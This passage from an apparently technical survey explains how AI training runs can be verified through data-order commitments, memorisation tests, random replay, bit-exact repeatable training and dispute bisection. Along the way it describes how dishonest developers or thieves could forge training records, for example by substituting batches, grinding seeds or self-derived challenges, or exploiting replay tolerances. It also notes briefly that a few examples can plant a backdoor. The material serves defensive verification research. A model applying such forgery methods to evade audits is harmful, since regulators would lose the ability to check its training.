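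Replacing a single example is easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same. The error depended on how well the network had learned the example. A well-learned example contributes little to the batch average, so another well-learned example can take its place. Early in training, suitable substitutes are hard to find. Over a run, the forger's error ranged from ten times to nearly 100,000 times the noise in honest training. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than that noise. But the unwanted example comes up once in every epoch, and the forger has to replace it each time.

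Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches can produce exactly the same update. For fully connected networks, they reduced the question to a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. A usable solution must also consist of valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 255, and valid labels. They conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Their measurements are good evidence that the known attacks fail on small networks, but they do not rule out that a better search method could succeed.

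Only a commitment to the order of the data prevents this kind of forging, because the developer must be free to decide which examples go into which batch. Hashing the data along with the finished record leaves that freedom, since the developer can replace the batches first and hash the replacements. Committing to the dataset before training leaves it too. The search uses real examples, so a developer could commit to a permitted dataset, train on a forbidden one, and afterwards assemble batches from the permitted data that give similar updates.

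### Starting weights, seeds and batch order

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to fix the order. Its aim was that the verifier should reject a false claim about the training data even if the prover uses more computation on the lie than on the original training. This is stricter than the aim of the 2021 scheme and closer to what a regulator needs.

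In their scheme the prover calculates the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the examples, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The last term is a 32-bit number that the prover picks, so that he can run several experiments on the same data. Public pseudo-random generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The verifier repeats the calculation, from the data or from their hashes alone, and compares the result with the record. This check is much stricter than the 2021 scheme's statistical test of the starting weights, which Choi and colleagues think a forger could pass with starting weights he chose himself.

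The scheme also makes it harder to fabricate batches. To make a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that batch. But changing even one bit of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the examples. Training would then reach the fabricated examples at different steps, with different weights, and they would probably be split across several batches.

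A dishonest prover can still try many seeds. The 32-bit number alone gives him more than four billion, and small changes to the data give him more. Choi and colleagues argue that he has no better method than guessing and checking, and that this is hopeless for starting weights because of a symmetry in neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Gradient descent works the same way in every arrangement. If a random start is equally likely to fall in any of them, so are the final weights. If the arrangements also lie far enough apart, at most one is close to the stolen weights, and a random start has at most a 1 in 10¹⁵⁸ chance of ending near them.

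The argument is informal and has exceptions. A linear model reaches nearly the same weights from any starting point. A network trained on labels that are all zero may always end with all its weights at zero, which makes every arrangement identical. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions keep the arrangements distinct, so the argument supports the cheapness assumption but does not prove it.

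Fixing the order also requires the prover to have the data before training begins. If the data arrive in large instalments, the prover can calculate a new seed for each. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody knows those results in advance.

Training programs use random numbers for other purposes too, such as cropping images or temporarily switching off some of the network's units. Choi and colleagues have the prover store the seeds for these numbers so that the verifier can repeat the steps. Deriving these seeds from the same hash would also stop the prover from choosing them.

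### Settings, code and checkpoints

In the forgery that steers the verifier towards genuine updates, the forger uses a very high learning rate to make those updates the largest. Committing to the learning-rate schedule before training would stop a prover from adjusting the rates once he knew the final weights. But a thief knows the final weights from the start, so he can commit to a strange schedule in advance. The verifier therefore also needs a rule about which schedules she accepts, for instance only smooth curves that a short formula describes. The prover might also secretly train at a lower rate than he declared, which Choi and colleagues list as an unexplored way to mask large changes in the weights.

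A verifier can use a hash of the training code to check that she is running the program the prover named, but that program may still be designed to cheat. For example, a thief could add a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the stolen model. Fang and colleagues point out that logging such a term would practically be a confession, because it contains the stolen weights, but someone still has to read the code to notice it. Jia and colleagues reduce the amount of code that needs reading by requiring algorithms from an accepted list.

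The prover commits to a checkpoint by publishing its hash, and later opens the commitment by handing over the file. The verifier uses the hash only to confirm that the file is the original, and compares the file with the weights she gets by replaying the training. If the prover submits the hashes with the finished record, he cannot alter a checkpoint after learning which stretches she will replay. Timestamping each hash as soon as the program saves the checkpoint also dates the intermediate stages of the run, so a thief who obtains the final weights in June cannot produce hashes stamped in March. A developer who lies about his data can still produce correctly timestamped hashes, because his checkpoints are genuine.

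In all these commitments the prover decides what to hash. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes leaving part of this to firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, which would hash the weights in the chip's memory at random times and log the hashes. The prover would also use the firmware to commit to settings and batches in advance. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and ask the prover for the training record behind each hash. A hash that matches no declared run would point to undeclared training.

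This puts part of the evidence outside the prover's control, as long as the prover can't tamper with the firmware and the inspectors know where the chips are. Shavit therefore also proposes monitoring the chip supply chain. A logged hash shows that certain weights were on a certain chip at a certain time, but the verifier needs another test to find out whether the declared data produced them. Choi and colleagues, who include Shavit, say that his paper defined the problem of verifying a complete training record, including the settings, but didn't solve it.

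The table lists what each commitment achieves. "Published" means that the commitment is part of a published protocol, and "inference" means that we inferred its value from the known forgeries.

| Commitment | When | Freedom removed | What remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each batch | With the finished record | Fabricating data after the verifier picks stretches | Forging batches before submission | Published: Jia and colleagues, Fang and colleagues |
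| Timestamp on the record | At submission | Copying the owner's record or claiming the same weights later | Theft before the owner's stamp; slightly altered weights | Published: Jia and colleagues, Fang and colleagues |
| Timestamped hash of the whole dataset | Before training | Designing data to fit known weights, if the prover does not yet have them | Choosing convenient batches; training on other data | Inference |
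| Starting weights from a data-derived seed | Before training | Starting near the stolen weights | Trying many seeds | Published: Choi and colleagues |
| Batch order from the same seed | Before training | Assembling or fabricating convenient batches | Adding undeclared batches | Published: Choi and colleagues |
| Other random seeds | Before training | Picking favourable random effects | Trying many seeds | Inference |
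| Learning rate and other settings | Before use | Changing the declared settings afterwards | Odd settings declared in advance; secret departures | Published: Shavit. Limits on allowed schedules: inference |
| Training code | Before training | Changing the program afterwards | Code that cheats as written | Inference |
| Stamped checkpoint hashes from the prover | As the program saves each one | Inventing the run afterwards | Genuine checkpoints with a false account of the data | Inference |
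| Weight hashes from the chip | At random times during training | Leaving a run out of the record | Tampered firmware; unknown chips | Published: Shavit |

### Testing every stretch without replaying it

A fixed data order is useful only if the verifier can tell whether training followed it. Choi and colleagues found a test that needs far less computation than replay, because a network does unusually well on examples it has just seen. They define the memorisation of an example d by a network with weights W as

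M(d, W) = (average loss on validation examples) − (loss on d)

The prover leaves the validation examples out of training. They come last in the order the seed determines, so he can't hand-pick them.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the data from each stretch of training was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch, and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models whose developer published the exact order of the training data. The pattern became clearer as model size increased from 70 million to a billion weights, and fainter towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

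To test the declared order of the training data, the verifier samples examples that the record assigns to one stretch of training and counts how many gained more memorisation over that stretch than the median example in the whole training set. If the declared order is false, each sampled example has an even chance of exceeding the median. The probability that at least 70 out of 100 would do so by luck is about 1 in 25,000.

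A similar count limits how much of the declared data the prover can have skipped. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about a tenth of them should fall in the lowest tenth of validation gains. If only 3 per cent of the declared examples fall that low, the prover can have skipped at most about 30 per cent of the declared data. Choi and colleagues simulated skips of 5, 50 and 95 per cent. With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, the estimate consistently distinguished even the 5 per cent skips from no skipping. Because a high estimate doesn't prove skipping, they use it as a reason to replay that stretch of training.

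They also simulated a forger who joins two training runs. The network's memory of earlier data ended abruptly after the join, which exposed the forgery without any replay of the training. In another simulation, the forger used evenly blended checkpoints to reach the final weights. A forger can space such checkpoints so that the loss looks regular, but they lacked the usual memorisation peaks because no training had produced them.

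In the full protocol, the verifier applies these tests to every stretch and looks for sudden changes in the validation loss and in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints. She then replays the stretches that look suspicious, along with a few random ones to measure how far the weights normally move.

The tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original training. This figure covers four sets of loss calculations, each on 1 per cent of the data, and a loss calculation takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same data. It excludes replay, which adds about 5.6 per cent for each of the GPT-2 run's 18 stretches that the verifier replays.

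Choi and colleagues say their defences address every attack on proof-of-learning published by then. For attacks that use convenient starting weights or fabricated data, they support this only with the argument about seeds, not with an experiment. They do not claim provable robustness. They call the tests an opening proposal and warn that a combination of attacks might get past defences that stop each attack separately. The verifier also has to be trustworthy, because she receives the data, the weights and the code.

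### Random checks after the commitment

The memorisation tests are statistical, so the verifier still has to replay stretches of training to settle doubtful cases, and it matters how those stretches are chosen. Replaying the largest updates failed because a forger could predict which ones would be checked. If the prover first commits to the complete record and the verifier then draws the stretches at random, a forger can't predict which ones will be replayed.

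Suppose the record has N stretches, of which m are false, and the verifier replays n different ones. The first stretch she draws is genuine with probability (N − m)/N. If it is, the second is genuine with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The probability that she draws only genuine stretches is therefore

P(miss) = [(N − m)/N] · [(N − m − 1)/(N − 1)] · … · [(N − m − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

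When m is small compared with N, this is close to (1 − n/N)^m, because each false stretch goes unchecked with probability 1 − n/N.

If a verifier replays 300 of 10,000 stretches of training, she misses any given false stretch 97 per cent of the time. If 100 stretches are false, she misses all of them with a probability of about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 per cent, so she catches the forgery about 95 per cent of the time. If only one is false, she catches it 3 per cent of the time, and would have to replay 9,500 stretches to reach 95 per cent.

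The chance of catching a false record therefore depends more on the share of the run that is false than on the run's length. If 1 per cent of the stretches are false, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 10,000 stretches or ten million. A thief with no training history has to invent most of the record, so a handful of checks will usually expose him. A developer who trained on forbidden data for only a few stretches has a good chance of escaping detection. So does a forger who joins two runs at a single point, unless the verifier also looks for the jump in the weights.

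These figures assume that a false stretch always fails replay. If a loose tolerance lets half of the false stretches pass, the chance of catching at least one of 100 with 300 checks falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. The figures also assume that the prover has committed to everything the verifier uses in the replay. If the prover had not committed to the data or settings for a stretch, he could wait until the checks were drawn and then choose values that made the replay pass.

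The random draw can come from the verifier, or from a public source such as a number that a public ledger produces after the commitment. With a public source, outsiders can confirm that nobody told the prover in advance which stretches would be checked.

Cryptographers often replace a live verifier with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover derives the challenge from a hash of his own commitment. He can then produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later. With 300 checks, this would be useless, because the prover could add a meaningless number to the record, compute the hash to see which stretches it selects, and change the number until it selects no false ones. With 100 false stretches, this would take about 21 attempts on average, or a fraction of a second. When the verifier draws the stretches, the prover gets only one attempt, and failure exposes him.

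Challenges that the prover derives himself therefore need much stronger soundness. If he makes T attempts, his chance of success can be as high as T · P(miss), and a graphics processor can compute a billion hashes in seconds. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent over a billion attempts, for a prover with 100 false stretches, would require opening about 2,100 stretches for replay instead of 300. Cryptographers commonly aim for a chance of 1 in 2¹²⁸ per attempt, which would require opening nearly 5,900 stretches, more than half the run. If only one stretch is false, even checking 9,999 of the 10,000 stretches would not be enough, because the prover would find a challenge that omits the false one after about 10,000 attempts.

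Choi and colleagues' seeds also come from a hash that the prover computes himself. This is less dangerous than letting him derive the challenges that way, because to cheat he would need a seed that leads to one particular outcome among an astronomical number, whereas he would only need a challenge that misses the parts of training he falsified. Choi and colleagues still require each instalment of data to be large enough that he cannot search through its possible orders.

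### Undeclared training and the tolerance

A commitment fixes what the prover declared, whether or not it is true, and cannot reveal what he left out. Choi and colleagues tested omissions by adding undeclared data to one stretch of GPT-2 training, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more data from GitHub, a site that hosts program code. The memorisation tests missed the additions, because the verifier cannot test for examples she does not know about. But the weights moved noticeably further in that stretch than in neighbouring ones, which would lead her to replay it.

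If a developer adds undeclared data throughout the run, no stretch looks unusual beside its neighbours, and the verifier must rely on the random replays to learn how far honest training moves the weights. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches can escape both checks. The protocol also misses small direct edits to the weights, and it cannot yet detect a small number of copyrighted texts or of examples that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special input triggers. In all these cases, every commitment in the record would open correctly.

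Replay could expose some of these omissions, depending on the tolerance δ, which the verifier has to set by measurement. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier replays a small image classifier on an RTX 4090 graphics processor, finds errors of about 10⁻⁸, and sets her tolerance there. The developer trained the classifier on an older Tesla V100. The error between those two processors can reach 10⁻⁶, so she rejects an honest record.

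If the prover also commits to the hardware and software, the verifier knows which machine to measure errors on. Some critics of data forging, cited by Suliman and colleagues, go further and say the verifier should reject any error. When Suliman and colleagues turned off the automatic tuning that changes the order of calculations, the error vanished on the original type of processor but became about ten times larger across the two types. They consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. A verifier without that hardware has to accept errors a hundred times larger than those she measures on her own machine, so a forger's errors can be that large too.

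## How can an exact commitment work when training is not exactly repeatable?

The commitments described so far bind the prover to its own files. They would be far more useful if the verifier could rerun part of the training, hash her result and compare it with the prover's hash. She would not need to allow for differences between the weights, and the prover could log a 32-byte hash in place of each checkpoint. Jia and colleagues rejected the idea because honest runs differ slightly, and even a slight difference makes the hashes unrelated. One remedy is to keep comparing the weights themselves within a tolerance. Another is to change the arithmetic so that both runs produce identical numbers. A third is to commit to something coarser than the exact weights, or to accept small errors in each operation.

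### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the order of addition matters:

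(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Training consists largely of long sums, and the order in which a machine adds the numbers depends on its design. Different orders can give different floating-point results, all valid under the rules of the format. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of threads and then combines their partial totals. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why two types of GPU do this differently. The GPUs have different numbers of computing units, so the software divides the work differently, and their memory delays differ, so threads finish in a different order.

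Software adds further variation. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that libraries contain several routines for the same operation and may choose one by timing them on the machine. Some routines let each thread add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change between runs, and even a single GPU can give different results. Training on four GPUs instead of two also changes the order.

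*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several differences between machines that are unrelated to the order of operations. Some machines compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Each platform's random-number generator also produces a different sequence from the same seed.

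Developers can already suppress the variation on one type of machine, and *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, describes this as increasingly standard in industry. It estimates that doing so reduces throughput by up to 37.9 per cent, whereas Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of only 2 per cent for Megatron Core, a widely used training library. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system behind DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, is deterministic from end to end. A verifier could then expect identical results if she used the same hardware and software, but not if she used a different type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, the seed and every setting for deterministic operation, and still obtained different models on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

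A difference in the last bit grows because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Rhyner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on an AMD and an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. They used a 4-bit number format, which makes training cheaper but more sensitive to such differences. With the manufacturers' routines, the two runs had different losses from the first step onward. Over 200 steps on web text, the typical difference in loss was 0.75 per cent, and the largest was 13 per cent.

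### Hashing the log but comparing the weights

The simplest solution is the checkpoint commitment described earlier, in which the verifier uses the hash only to confirm that she has the original file, then checks that the weights agree to within δ. Hardware noise no longer interferes with the commitment, but choosing δ is as hard as before. The prover also has to keep every full checkpoint, because the verifier can't compute a distance from a hash alone.

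### Recording how the prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues wanted the two runs to match exactly. Hardware differences first appear in the last digits of a result, so in their method the prover trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This usually erases the differences.

Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The prover's GPU may compute a value just above the halfway point and round up, while the verifier's computes one just below it and rounds down. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with coarser formats, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 at 32 bits and then rounding the total to 16 bits. The result is 23.390625 or 23.375, depending on the order of addition.

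The prover therefore logs which way he rounded, and the verifier copies him when her own result falls on the other side of the halfway point. Copying him everywhere would cause errors when the true result is very close to a 32-bit number. One GPU may then compute a result just above that number and round down, while the other computes a result just below it and rounds up. Both arrive at the same number, but if the verifier copied the prover's "down", she would get the next 32-bit number below. So when his result is within a set threshold of a 32-bit number, the prover logs an instruction to ignore the entry.

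Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare for one epoch. With the rounding log, the two runs matched exactly in every pairing, which rounding alone did not achieve. In their unoptimised prototype, the prover took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the verifier took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

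The size of the log is a bigger problem. After compression, the log takes 91 to 96 MB per step for ResNet-50, about as much as a 32-bit copy of that network's weights. With batches of 64 images, the run has 78,200 steps, so the full log exceeds 7 TB. For GPT-2, the log takes 18 to 20 MB per step, less than a hundredth of the storage that Srivastava and colleagues calculate for saving the model at every step. Almost all of the log goes unused because the verifier corrects only 20 to 25 roundings per step, but the prover cannot tell in advance which roundings will need correction.

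In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that nothing guarantees that hardware differences stay within the extra digits. Srivastava and colleagues do rely on measured thresholds, which sufficed for the usual layers. Their method therefore still contains a small tolerance, because it assumes a limit on how far two machines can differ on a single layer.

A dishonest prover could also manipulate the rounding log. If he knows which GPU the verifier uses, he can work out which roundings are close calls and choose the directions that suit him. Srivastava and colleagues think he gains little, partly because close calls are rare within one step, though at 25 per step the ResNet-50 run has nearly two million. A stronger argument is that he can choose only among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced. In their measurements, hardware differences also changed the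 model much less than a different shuffling of the data did. They leave open what a prover could achieve by choosing his roundings deliberately.

### Fixing the order of addition

Arun and colleagues make every machine add in the same order. Their library, RepOps, rewrites the standard operations to do this. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one after another, so the prover doesn't need a rounding log. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, which builds a network for outsourced machine learning.

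Some of the GPU's capacity goes unused as a result. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67 per cent longer than with the usual libraries on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 per cent longer on the older, smaller T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight Llama took 126 per cent longer. This version used 32-bit precision and one GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs at lower precision.

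Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended the method to a cluster by fixing the order in which GPUs combine their gradients and defining the sequence of training data independently of the number of GPUs. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. They published the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. They also supply a program that replays any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The OPEN-1B run appears to be the largest complete training run that outsiders can replay bit for bit on different hardware.

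Gensyn measured its repeatable training as 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary 16-bit training in PyTorch, the standard software. The 5.2 figure is for the full cluster but excludes hashing, which takes about six seconds per step. With hashing included, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second against PyTorch's 1,136,000, so the actual run was about 6.7 times slower. That speed depended on doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers. On a single eight-GPU machine, the repeatable 16-bit version was 12 times slower than PyTorch.

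Rhyner and colleagues reduced the cost by making the order irrelevant for most sums. Their 4-bit format allows only a few values, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 6, each multiplied by a power of two that a block of 32 numbers shares. In a small enough unit, all these numbers are whole. Write a_k and b_k for the whole numbers that the computer multiplies and adds. If

Σ |a_k · b_k| < 2²⁴

then every partial total fits into the 24 digits of the 32-bit format. As long as the numbers also stay within the format's range, nothing is ever rounded, and every order gives the same answer.

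Checking this condition directly would take as much work as the sum itself. CertiSum uses upper limits that are quick to compute from statistics collected once for each row, such as the sum of all |a_k| multiplied by the largest |b_k|. If the limit is below 2²⁴, it keeps the result of the fast routine. Otherwise it tries tighter limits and, if those fail too, recomputes the sum exactly. For web text, 99.2 per cent of the matrix results needed no more than 24 digits. Some parts of training, including the attention mechanism, rarely pass the check, so CertiSum computes them exactly from the start.

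Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and the weights and the optimiser's internal state matched bit for bit between the two. They also matched when the team changed the number of AMD GPUs during the run. For models of 8 to 14 billion weights and the larger input sizes, exact training took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than an inexact version of the same 4-bit training. At those sizes, the exact version was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training.

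| Work | Largest training test | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights, one epoch of fine-tuning | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long |
| Arun and colleagues | Speed tests on Llama, 1 billion weights (8 billion for fine-tuning) | Single NVIDIA GPUs | 1.7 to 4.7 times as long for 1 billion weights |
| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B, 1.61 billion weights, complete run | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as 16-bit PyTorch, without hashing |
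| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.12 to 1.61 times as long as inexact 4-bit training at larger input sizes |

These baselines differ too much for a direct ranking. CertiSum has the most promising overhead, but its 200 steps of 4,096 tokens total about 0.8 million tokens, compared with 400 billion for OPEN-1B. Rhyner and colleagues also timed it on at most four GPUs, all of them AMD. Nobody has yet published a complete training run that repeats exactly across hardware with only a modest slowdown.

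The prover might also be able to keep the manufacturer's fast routines if the verifier could reproduce his chip's results exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce the computations of a GPU's specialised matrix units bit for bit on an ordinary processor. That would shift the extra work from the prover to the verifier, who would do it only for the parts of training she replays.

### Commitments that tolerate small differences

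The third remedy does not require changing the hardware. Rounding the weights before hashing them rarely absorbs the small differences between runs. Suppose the prover rounds to multiples of 0.01 and an honest replay differs by 0.000001 in each weight. About one weight in 10,000 then rounds differently. ResNet-20 has 270,000 weights, so about 27 would round differently, and the hashes would not match.

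Jia and colleagues suggested locality-sensitive hashes, which give similar outputs for similar inputs. A simple version computes 100 weighted sums of all the network's weights, using random coefficients. Similar sets of weights give similar sums, which the verifier can compare within a tolerance. But a forger who knows the coefficients can change the 270,000 weights in at least 269,900 independent directions without changing any of the sums, so the sums are not a binding commitment. The verifier could choose the coefficients after the prover has committed, but then the prover needs an ordinary hash to commit with, and the verifier still has to set a tolerance.

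Error limits for individual operations are more promising. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, treat a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications and work out how much rounding error each may produce. For a sum of n numbers, the standard worst-case limit is

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ γ · Σ|x_i|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ at 32 bits. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent is about 16 times smaller.

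Errors in honest runs are smaller still. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and tripled those figures to set a second limit. For language models, this measured limit was 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical one.

The researchers then attacked their own check by adding small errors throughout the network to change its answer. Under the worst-case limit, the attack succeeded in up to 59 per cent of attempts on BERT-large, an older language model. Under the probabilistic limit, it never succeeded against BERT-large but succeeded in up to 2.4 per cent of attempts against Qwen3-8B. Under the measured limit, it never succeeded, even when they tripled that limit again, and the check wrongly disputed none of 1,000 honest runs.

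These experiments cover only inference, where Yao and colleagues found no systematic build-up of error from a network's first operation to its last. Training gives an attacker many more opportunities, because each step's weights feed into the next and the attacker can use the permitted error again at each of tens of thousands of steps. The measured limits also raise the question of how to choose δ again, although a limit on a single operation leaves a forger much less room than a limit on a whole stretch of training.

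### Finding the first disagreement

When honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree about a training run can find where their runs diverged by exchanging a few hashes. Suppose the prover and a challenger each run the same 78,200 steps and build a Merkle tree over the checkpoints from every step. If the roots match, all the checkpoints match.

If the roots differ, each party reveals the two hashes directly below its root, one for the earlier half of the run and one for the later half. If the parties' hashes for the earlier half differ, the first disagreement lies there. Otherwise, it lies in the later half. They repeat this at each level down, and the stretch in dispute shrinks from 78,200 steps to 39,100, then 19,550, and so on. Because 78,200 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072), they reach a single step after 17 rounds. The 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B would take the same number.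 Each party sends about one kilobyte in total.

A referee now has one checkpoint that both parties accept and two conflicting versions of the next. She runs that single step to see who is right. Neither party can alter its claimed checkpoints during the dispute, because the hashes it reveals must combine to give the hash above them, and so on up to the root it has already published.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted this procedure from work on blockchains, and Arun and colleagues modified it for larger models. Hashing a Llama with eight billion weights and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every training step. The parties therefore log only, say, 20 checkpoints at first. Once they find the interval in which they diverge, they re-run it and log 20 more checkpoints inside it. For 78,200 steps this takes four rounds, and each party repeats less than 6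 per cent of the training.

Their second change spares the referee from running a whole step, which for a large model needs a powerful machine. The parties compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in the disputed step until they find the first operation on which they disagree. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed model design. If they disagree about an input, they have to trace it to the agreed checkpoint or an earlier operation. The referee runs the operation herself only if they agree on its inputs but claim different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

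Bisection catches a single false step with certainty, whereas a verifier who replays 300 of 10,000 stretches at random has a 3 per cent chance of catching it. This certainty requires a challenger to repeat the entire training run, with hardware to match and the same data, code, settings and starting weights. At least one party has to be honest, because if both submit the same false result, they have no dispute to resolve. Both must also keep answering, so Srivastava and colleagues treat a prover who misses a deadline as having failed the audit.

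These conditions suit outsourced training, where the client supplies the data and can hire two competing companies. A regulator would have to find a second organisation able to repeat the training of a large model, and persuade the developer to share the training data with that organisation.

The procedure fails without exact repetition, because two honest parties with different GPUs would disagree at the first step and the referee would rule against one of them over a rounding difference. Yao and colleagues avoid this by starting a dispute only when the results differ by more than the measured limits. Once the parties have narrowed the dispute to one operation, a referee applies the theoretical limit, or a committee with an honest majority votes using the measured one.

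### What exact repetition stops

Requiring an exact match rules out forgeries that depend on a tolerance. If a forger submits checkpoints along a straight line to the stolen weights and declares a tiny learning rate, he fails at the first step the verifier replays, because his next checkpoint differs from the one she computes. The same check catches small direct edits to the weights, undeclared training examples, and a learning rate other than the declared one. An honest prover always passes, however many stretches the verifier replays.

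Substituting batches also becomes much harder, because a developer who wants to deny having used certain examples can no longer blame a small difference on hardware noise and has to find other batches that give exactly the same result. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding them may be infeasible. Low-precision weights could make it easier, because two slightly different updates may round to the same weights. OPEN-1B's hashes prevent such a substitution by covering the batches, gradients and optimiser's state as well as the weights.

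A false step still goes unnoticed if nobody replays it. The single hash at the end of the run only fixes what Donaghy and colleagues declared, and the evidence comes from replaying the steps, although they write that the hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". One step of OPEN-1B occupied 48 GPUs for about 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need about 20 minutes to replay it and more than three years to replay the whole run. They therefore hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps. If the volunteers chose steps at random, 80,957 replays, one for each step in the run, would leave about 37 per cent of the steps unchecked, and covering every step would take nearly a million. Full coverage matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

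Exact replay neither stops a developer from trying many seeds nor establishes precedence. A thief looking for a sequence of genuine training steps that reaches the stolen weights with little compute now has to match every bit, but nobody has proved that he cannot find such a sequence.

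## What guarantee do commitments with partial replay give?

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) prove a limit on the probability that false steps go undetected when a verifier replays only a sample of a training run. Their scheme commits to the data, the weights and the optimiser's state at every step, and the verifier replays a random 1 per cent of the steps. They tested it on language models with 100 million to two billion weights.

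In proof-of-learning, the verifier replays stretches of training on her own machine after the run. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a recording program runs beside the training program on the prover's machine, replays selected steps almost immediately, and writes the results to a certificate. The verifier can later check the certificate's hashes and signatures on an ordinary processor, without repeating any training. But because the recording program runs on the prover's machine, she needs some reason to believe that it worked correctly.

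### One training step

Before the run, the recording program writes an opening entry with a hash of the starting weights, a random number used only for this run, and a hash of the compiled program that performs the training step. Compilers for graphics processors can already produce such a program with no hidden inputs. The recording program also measures the compiled program's size, because a prover could otherwise store undeclared training data inside it.

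Each step then goes as follows:

1. The recording program hashes the batch. It also computes a short number for every passage of a fixed length, by treating the tokens as digits of a large number and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. Anyone who has a document can compute the same numbers and look them up in the certificate, to learn whether the model was trained on any passage of it.
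2. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q and hashes the result. Q has far fewer columns than the weight matrix, so each row of weights shrinks to a few weighted sums, called a sketch.
3. It hashes the optimiser's state, such as running averages of past gradients, using secret random coefficients that it discards afterwards. Two different states have the same hash with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵀ after T rounds, apart from a negligible risk in the final hash.
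4. The training program carries out the step, and the recording program sketches the new weights and hashes the new state.
5. From a keyed hash of these commitments, the recording program derives a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step. The prover doesn't know the key, so he can't predict the draw or try out alternatives.
6. In a replay, the recording program restores the old weights and state and runs the committed step again. It compares the sketch of the new weights, the whole optimiser state, and one weight chosen at random.
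7. It signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous entry, and derives a new signing key for the next one. Each key signs a single entry, so someone who steals the current key can't rewrite earlier entries.

When the prover releases a checkpoint, the recording program also hashes the complete file, so the verifier can later confirm that the published model belongs to the recorded run.

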